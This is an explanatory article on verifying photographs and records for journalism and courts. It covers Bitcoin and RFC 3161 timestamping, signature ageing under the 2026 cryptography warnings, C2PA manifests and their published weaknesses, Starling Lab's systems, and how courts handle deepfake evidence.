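If x20 equals the root in the Bitcoin transaction, her picture was in the tree. The proof also gives the order in which to join each pair. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the 20 siblings take 640 bytes, much less than a thumbnail of the picture. With twice as many files, she would need one more sibling. A complete proof is somewhat longer because it continues through Bitcoin's own tree of transactions to the block that carries the date.

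A forger would have to find a different picture that led to the same root in the old tree, and nobody knows how to do that. The photographer gets a provisional timestamp in about a second, but the full proof has to wait for Bitcoin, and until then a "calendar" server holds the missing part. The server can't fake a date, and the worst it can do is go offline, which matters mainly in the first few hours. OpenTimestamps' *A timestamping proof standard* lists four free calendars that depend on donations. Once the proof is finished, the photographer should download it and keep it with the picture so that she no longer needs the calendar.

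| | RFC 3161 | OpenTimestamps |
|---|---|---|
| What a checker relies on | The company's honesty, clock and key | SHA-256 and the Bitcoin blockchain |
| Precision | Usually seconds | Two or three hours, almost certainly within a day |
| Wait for a full proof | Seconds | Usually a few hours |
| Long-term danger | Someone steals the company's key or breaks its signature method | The owner loses the proof, or the calendar closes before she downloads it |

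If the polls closed at nine on election night, a good RFC 3161 timestamp from 8.46 would show that the picture existed before then, but a Bitcoin timestamp would not be precise enough. The lab's engineer generally recommends RFC 3161 with a good third party, unless a project really needs to avoid trusting anyone, and says people can use both. I think this advice is right for most newsrooms, though it is striking from a lab whose launch funders promote decentralised technology.

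Neither method can show that a file is the only version. In Todd's example, a colleague denies what he wrote in a chat. The timestamp proves only that a log existed, and someone could have timestamped two conflicting logs and later produced whichever was more useful. Someone who prepared both a real and a doctored photograph in advance could do the same. A timestamp is most convincing when it predates any reason to cheat, as when an archive saved a web page two years before anyone thought of suing over it.

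### Copies that nobody can recall

Storing a record on many nodes makes it hard to destroy, but also hard to withdraw. A witness may agree to be filmed and learn five years later that the recording puts her family in danger. USC can delete the file from its own node, but it can't force 20 storage providers in different countries to delete theirs, or reach anyone who has already downloaded a copy.

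An archive can put only the hash on a public ledger and keep the recording private, as the ballot-box photographer could. This works well for a video but less well for a short document such as a form with a name on it, because someone could hash copies of the form with thousands of likely names until one matched. Adding a long random number to the form before hashing it prevents this, provided the archive keeps the number secret.

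The other reply is to encrypt the recording before copying it, then destroy the key if the witness withdraws. This makes every copy unreadable at once, without any help from the storage providers. Filecoin's sealing does not do this, since anyone can reverse it. But the method fails if someone has kept the key or eventually breaks the encryption. *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt when they become able to. On a public storage network, they may not need to intercept the data, because they can request a copy.

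The danger depends on how the archive handles its keys. Future quantum computers mainly threaten public-key encryption, which people often use to send keys. They are much less of a threat to strong ciphers such as AES-256, which encrypt the file itself. An archive that uses AES-256 and keeps the key offline is therefore much safer than one that encrypts the key with an older public-key method and stores it next to the file. I would still keep encrypted copies off public networks if the testimony could get someone killed.

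### Signatures that age

A signature can become untrustworthy while the picture still matters. Suppose the photographer signed her picture on election night and got a timestamp for the signature a minute later. In March a thief copies her private key, and she announces that nobody should trust it any more. In April he signs a fake picture with it and dates the signature to election night. Both signatures pass the mathematical check, but only hers has a timestamp from before the theft.

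She has to timestamp the signature as well as the picture. A timestamp on the picture alone would show that it existed on election night, but the thief could still have made the signature in April. She also has to know roughly when the theft happened. If the thief had secretly copied the key a month before the election, he could have signed and timestamped a forgery on election night.

A break in the signature method itself would be like everyone's key leaking at once, and that risk became less remote in December 2026. On the 2nd, three US government bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that there was no immediate and widespread threat. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also told operators of classified and military networks to remove several methods, including some widely used to secure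 websites and sign software, though it did not say that anyone had broken them. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies joined the call for a faster move to quantum-resistant methods.

The public doesn't know which methods are affected. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that the US standards agency, NIST, named no algorithms in its statement the next day, though it promised to retire "quantum-vulnerable" standards sooner. He also passes on an unconfirmed report that someone has broken P-256, a very common signature method that the C2PA standard allows. Schneier considers the source of the report reliable. Cryptographers may call a method broken when an attack is faster than it should be but still impractical. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity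 experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to move quickly.

The warnings matter more for signatures than for hashes. "Quantum-vulnerable" normally refers to public-key methods such as RSA and elliptic curves, not to hash functions such as SHA-256. If the elliptic curve P-256 were broken, a registered hash would still show that a picture had not changed, and an OpenTimestamps proof would still show when it existed, because old proofs depend on hashes and Bitcoin's chain of blocks. RFC 3161 timestamps are more vulnerable, since timestamping companies generally sign them with RSA or elliptic curves. The lab's engineer gave his advice in 2024. For a record that has to last fifty years, the option of using both OpenTimestamps and RFC 3161 now looks much better than RFC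 3161 alone.

An archive can also renew its evidence by hashing each record together with its signature and old timestamp, then getting a new timestamp that uses a stronger method. It has to do this while the old methods are still secure and repeat it whenever a method starts to look weak. It can't repair a missed renewal afterwards. Otto (2026) makes a similar point about computer systems generally in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, arguing that being able to change algorithms matters more than faith in any one of them. In June 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to move their most important systems to quantum-resistant signatures by 2031. An archive could reasonably aim for the same date, but it should timestamp its existing signatures now.

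Even then, nobody outside a few companies and governments knows when these weaknesses first became usable. Soghoian asks whether the NSA had found them earlier, which only people with access to classified information can answer. If somebody could already forge P-256 signatures in 2024, a timestamp from 2025 would not rule out a forgery. Very few people could have done so, which should reassure a newspaper defending a picture of ballot boxes, but a court weighing evidence against a government with its own codebreakers has more reason for doubt.

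## Verify: checking edits, sources and context

Before the newspaper prints the ballot-box picture it bought, an editor crops out a lamp post, lightens the shadows and adds a caption. These edits are normal practice, but the published picture's hash no longer matches the one the photographer registered on election night. To connect the two files, the reader needs a record of the changes and a reason to trust that record.

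### What a C2PA manifest contains

The main standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and the BBC. Its basic unit is the manifest, which C2PA (2025) also calls a Content Credential. A manifest has four main parts:

- statements about the file, such as which camera took it and what an editor changed
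- a hash of the picture, which ties the statements to this particular file
- a signature that covers the statements and the hash
- a certificate, in which an outside organisation vouches for the signing key

A checking tool, or validator, recalculates the hashes, checks the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted issuers. When the editor crops the picture, her software writes a new manifest that records the crop and names the earlier version as an "ingredient", which may have its own manifest. A reader can use these manifests to trace the picture back towards the original photo.

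The signature normally belongs to the camera or the software. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, explains that a newspaper has to add a second signed statement, with its own certificate, to vouch for the picture under its own name. Without that statement, a reader may learn which program exported the file but not who vouches for it.

Starling Lab was involved before C2PA existed. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *CAI spotlight*, Dotan co-wrote the white paper that the Adobe-led initiative published in August 2020. Starling Lab's *Image authentication* describes the early specifications and private test version of Photoshop that Adobe then gave the lab, which used them for 78 Days. C2PA formed in February 2021 and released its first full specification in January 2022, so the 78 Days pictures carry a forerunner of today's format.

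### The Reuters edit log

The 2023 trial with Canon and Reuters went further and tried to record every change between the camera and the reader. Simon describes the route:

1. After checking the camera's signature, the lab's server logged the picture's creation and its arrival in Fotoware, Reuters' photo system.
2. When an editor changed a caption or other metadata, the lab's server added an entry to the picture's C2PA manifest. It also recorded the change in a private database, ProvenDB, and registered the entry's hash on the Hedera ledger.
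3. When an editor opened the picture in Photoshop, Photoshop tracked the edits in a manifest. The picture's return to Fotoware produced another entry in ProvenDB and on Hedera.
4. At publication, the system packed the camera's signature, the original metadata and the edit history into the final picture.

Each save in Fotoware's web system overwrote the previous version, so the log gave Reuters a history it had previously lacked. But the log doesn't show whether an edit was acceptable. If an editor had erased a third man from the ballot-box picture, the log would contain a Photoshop entry as valid as the one for lightening the shadows. A reader would have to compare the two versions to notice the erasure.

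Fotoware caused the most trouble. It changed every uploaded file, which also invalidated C2PA manifests, so the lab had to create a separate metadata area for its own records. Photoshop couldn't add a C2PA manifest and export its change log at the same time. The C2PA checking website misread large numbers until Adobe helped fix it, and a public tool for reading Hedera stopped working without warning.

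Simon gives no figures for how many edits the log caught or missed, or how much of the editors' time it took. Outsiders can examine only the two published photographs. The trial shows that the parts can work together, but a news agency handling thousands of pictures a day would need to know much more.

### How strong is the standard?

The manifest sits inside the picture file, so its hash can't cover the whole file without including itself. C2PA therefore lets software list an "exclusion range" of bytes for the hash to skip. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found that Google's Pixel 10 Pro also put the GPS location in this range. They changed the location in a signed photograph, and a validator from the ProofMode project accepted the file and displayed the false location. A forger could use the same method to make a genuine picture of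 men loading boxes in one town appear to have been taken in another.

Their April paper describes several other weaknesses:

- Nothing in the signed data refers to the trusted timestamp, so an attacker can remove it and attach another. An honest timestamping company issues only the current time, so the likeliest use is to make a picture look newer than it is. The mayor's office could make the ballot-box picture appear to date from a week after the election.
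- Validators don't have to check whether anyone has revoked a certificate. Months after Nikon revoked the one behind Horshack's AI image, one validator still called the signature valid and another called it invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation.
- Some signed files stop validating when certificates expire. A picture from an Arizona election office's pilot passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. US law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months.

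The paper concludes that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence. It also says that C2PA achieves none of its security goals, which is harsher than the researchers' earlier view. The February announcement of their talk, UMBC Cyber Defense Lab's *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), described C2PA's statements as tamper-evident. The April paper counts the use of stolen or revoked keys as a failure of every goal. That is reasonable for a court, which has to consider stolen keys, but none of the published attacks changes a signed statement without access to a signing key.

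An early 2026 report from Microsoft, which helped to found C2PA, is more favourable, though within narrow limits. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) examined 60 combinations of results from manifests, hidden watermarks and fingerprints used to recognise similar images. Only 20 gave high confidence that a file and its statements were unchanged, and all 20 depended on a valid manifest whose hash matched the file. They also assumed that a secure cloud service had created and signed the file. They say that a conventional offline camera cannot give high confidence, and recommend secure enclaves inside the device.

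So the more favourable findings apply better to AI companies labelling their own images than to a photographer behind a town hall. The Microsoft report also describes an attack that doesn't require breaking any cryptography. Someone opens the real ballot-box picture in an AI tool, erases a pebble and exports it. The new manifest correctly records that AI modified the picture, and the mayor's office can use that label to discredit it. Young and colleagues recommend that validators show the location of the edit and a thumbnail of the original, which would make the trick obvious.

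By late August 2026, C2PA's news page listed no reply to the April paper. The closest to a reply was a July statement from IPTC, which says that recent versions have dealt with early problems, for example by requiring secure timestamps. Requiring a timestamp doesn't resolve the paper's concern, because an attacker can still swap the timestamp if nothing in the signed data refers to it. Golaszewski and colleagues say that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of their concerns. The photographer has some protection if she also registered her original file on election night, since that record doesn't depend on C2PA.

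### When the manifest disappears

Most readers will never receive the manifest. Screenshots, re-encoding and most upload systems remove it, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). LinkedIn shows a "cr" icon on pictures that arrive with valid manifests, but strips the manifest from the copy it displays, so a reader who downloads that copy has no manifest to check. IPTC defends removal as part of the design, because many tools have legitimate reasons to discard metadata.

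A publisher can keep a copy of the manifest in an online database and use an invisible watermark or a fingerprint to find it again. C2PA calls these "soft bindings". *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) explains that the standard forbids using them in place of the exact hash. If a social network has compressed the ballot-box picture, the watermark may lead to the right manifest, but the hash won't match the compressed copy. Young and colleagues would treat the result as low-confidence and avoid showing it to the general public, although an investigator could compare the copy with a stored thumbnail.

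From January 2027, a California law will require large platforms to keep provenance data where technically feasible. That should help preserve manifests that reach a platform intact, but it can't restore provenance data lost when someone takes a screenshot.

### Signing one fact at a time

A picture's context also changes after publication. A reporter identifies the van's driver in May, and in June the electoral office disputes the time. The lab's older system packed each file and its metadata into a ZIP archive, which Cole says made it hard to add new information or link related files. Its replacement, Authenticated Attributes, stores each fact as a separate attestation. In simplified form, one about the picture's location looks like this:

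attestation = (CID of the picture, "location", "behind the town hall")

signature = Sign(private key, hash of the attestation)

time proof = Timestamp(hash of the attestation + signature)

Capilongo (2024), in *Working on Authenticated Data with Authenticated Attributes*, sets out four steps for checking one:

1. Obtain the attestation, either from a database or as a separate file supplied with the picture.
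2. Calculate the CID of your own copy of the picture and compare it with the one in the attestation.
3. Check that the signature is valid and belongs to the person or organisation you expect.
4. Check the time proof against the Bitcoin blockchain, to show that the signed attestation existed by a certain time.

At the second step, a reader with a compressed copy will find no match unless a publisher has recorded how the copy relates to the original file. At the third step, the reader has to decide which signers to trust.

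If the photographer attests that she took the picture at 8.46, and the electoral office attests that the boxes left at 9.30, the system keeps both statements, with their signatures and dates, and doesn't decide which is correct. If the office later changes its time to 8.45, the earlier version stays in the log. A reporter can see who changed their account and when, which is often more useful than a single "verified" label. But the lab overstates when it says these attestations "cannot be faked", since a signed statement can still be false.

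### Keeping a detail private

Because each fact has its own signature, the newspaper can publish the time and withhold or encrypt the location without invalidating the signature on the time. C2PA also allows a publisher to remove a statement while leaving its hash in the signed manifest, so readers can see that something is missing. IPTC says that many tools don't yet support this properly. For now it advises publishers to strip all the old C2PA data and sign a fresh manifest containing only what they will vouch for. That protects the photographer, but readers have to trust the newspaper about everything that happened before publication.

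With both methods, the photographer must either reveal a location or hide it. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Awan and Collomosse, 2026) proposes an intermediate option using zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a hidden value passes a test without revealing the value. The photographer could prove that she was within two kilometres of the town hall without disclosing that she took the picture from her kitchen window.

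Their software removes the exact coordinates and attaches a proof that

sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ sin²(Δλ/2) ≤ sin²(R/2E)

Here φ₁ and φ₂ are the latitudes of the camera and the town hall, Δφ and Δλ are the differences in latitude and longitude, R is the permitted distance and E is the Earth's radius. The inequality is the standard formula for distance on a globe, rearranged so that the computer doesn't have to calculate the distance. Sines and cosines take a lot of computation inside such a proof, so the software approximates them. At the scale of a city, the error was within 36 metres in 99% of tests. A laptop took 0.64 seconds to make a proof and about 0.2 seconds to check one.

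The method is still a prototype, and C2PA has no standard place for such proofs. The proofs also depend on the data signed at capture. If a rooted phone signed false coordinates, the proof would still confirm that the false location was near the town hall. If the camera left the location outside the signed data, as the Pixel did, there would be no signed location to base a proof on.

Checking a picture can also expose the person who checks it. McCollum (2026), in *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems*, reports that websites that check pictures receive the whole file, the user's IP address and the time of the check. Even a tool that ran on the user's own device contacted a server every minute during a session. A journalist whose picture could put someone in danger should check it offline if she can.

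### Unaltered but misleading

Even if every step so far works perfectly, the ballot-box picture could still mislead. An election observer may have been standing just outside the frame, or the photographer may have waited until he had left. Dan Boneh calls the lab's aim "glass to glass", an unbroken cryptographic chain from the lens to the reader's screen. Simon, in *Analogies for a Decentralized Web of Trust*, calls the trust that technology alone provides "a cryptographically sealed castle built on sand". He accepts that people remain outside the chain, since someone still decides what to film, how to frame it and when to start.

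He proposes collecting signed accounts from several independent people and institutions and treating their disagreements as information, as a court does with witnesses. One person may lie or make a mistake, but it is harder to get several unconnected people to tell the same lie.

The lab has applied this to web pages through Witness Servers, an idea it was already developing in 2022 (Starling Lab, 2022). When a researcher archives a page, servers at other institutions make and sign their own copies at the same moment. Starling Lab's *Witness Servers* names the Harvard Library Innovation Lab and the Atlantic Council as possible hosts. The copies may differ in details such as cookie notices, but if the main text matches, a dishonest archivist would have needed accomplices at the other institutions to falsify it. This addresses the weakness of an ordinary web archive, which depends on trusting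 one archivist. It also helps small organisations, whose evidence courts may trust less than a university's.

Witness Servers are still a prototype, and they can show only what a website displayed. They can't confirm what the election-night photo of the van shows. For that, the newspaper needs another witness, security camera footage or the electoral office's records. The signers must also be independent of one another. If five newspapers sign a caption they all copied from one agency, the reader still has only one source for it.

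### In court

The lab has sent its evidence to a court, but no ruling has tested it. *Creating Human Records that Stand the Test of Time* says that the lab made two submissions about the Kharkiv schools to the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. Rose and Simon, who wrote the paper, report no outcome and say they don't know what standards for admitting evidence will apply when the case is heard. Anyone can send material to the prosecutor, so the submissions don't show that a judge would accept the method.

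The closest the lab has come to a courtroom test was a mock hearing for British barristers on 19 July 2025, organised with the Inner Temple and others. In the fictional case, a pilot admitted bombing a military target in Yemen at 9.00 but denied returning at about 10.30 to hit the rescuers. The evidence included a video with two C2PA manifests, one from the Sony camera that filmed it and one from an investigative group that said it had verified the video. Six barristers questioned the lab's expert witness during a four-hour session.

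According to Starling Lab's *Training British Barristers in Interrogating Authenticated Digital Evidence* (2025), the barristers' questions about C2PA didn't get past how easily someone can remove the data and how hard it is to obtain a certificate. The first hardly mattered for a video that still had both manifests. The second was a good question, but the barristers didn't pursue the lack of a detailed report on the investigative group's certificate, a gap the lab had left on purpose. They might also have asked who set the camera's clock, since the case depended on the time of the second strike. The lab blames the format and the shortage of time more than the barristers, but a real court could easily spend its time on the wrong questions too.

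Signed evidence may also make unsigned evidence seem less credible. C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment* lists the risk that its signals will reinforce existing inequalities in whose accounts people believe. IPTC hopes that missing C2PA data will one day be enough to suggest that content "might not be trustworthy". That would be a poor rule for a court, since platforms routinely remove the data from genuine pictures.

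The legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn raised the same danger in a 2026 talk to the lab's students. A lawyer could teach jurors to expect provenance data, then attack a poorer witness's phone picture for lacking it, while a wealthier witness produces pictures from a $9,000 camera. Some ordinary phones can now sign pictures too, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

Pfefferkorn first argued in *"Deepfakes" in the Courtroom* (2020) that courts don't need new rules to deal with deepfakes, and she still thinks so, according to Starling Lab's *This Isn't Our First Rodeo* (2026). Courts were already dealing with faked double exposures in the 1860s, and lawyers can challenge a file's origin or custody under the existing rules. In a survey sent in January 2026, 98% of more than 900 US federal judges had never encountered a deepfake challenge. Of the 15 who had, only five thought rule changes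 deserved consideration.

Other scholars disagree. Delfino considers the existing standards inadequate because they predate deepfakes. *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI Generated Evidence* (Grossman and Grimm, 2025) considers applying them flexibly or changing them slightly. The survey supports Pfefferkorn's view that there is no flood of disputes, but it can't count fakes that nobody challenged.

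Her approach would suit the ballot-box photographer well if the photographer is willing to testify. She can tell the court where she stood and what she saw, and the other side can question her. Her signature and timestamp would support her account. If she has to remain anonymous or dies before the trial, the court will have to rely much more on the file and on whoever else can vouch for it.
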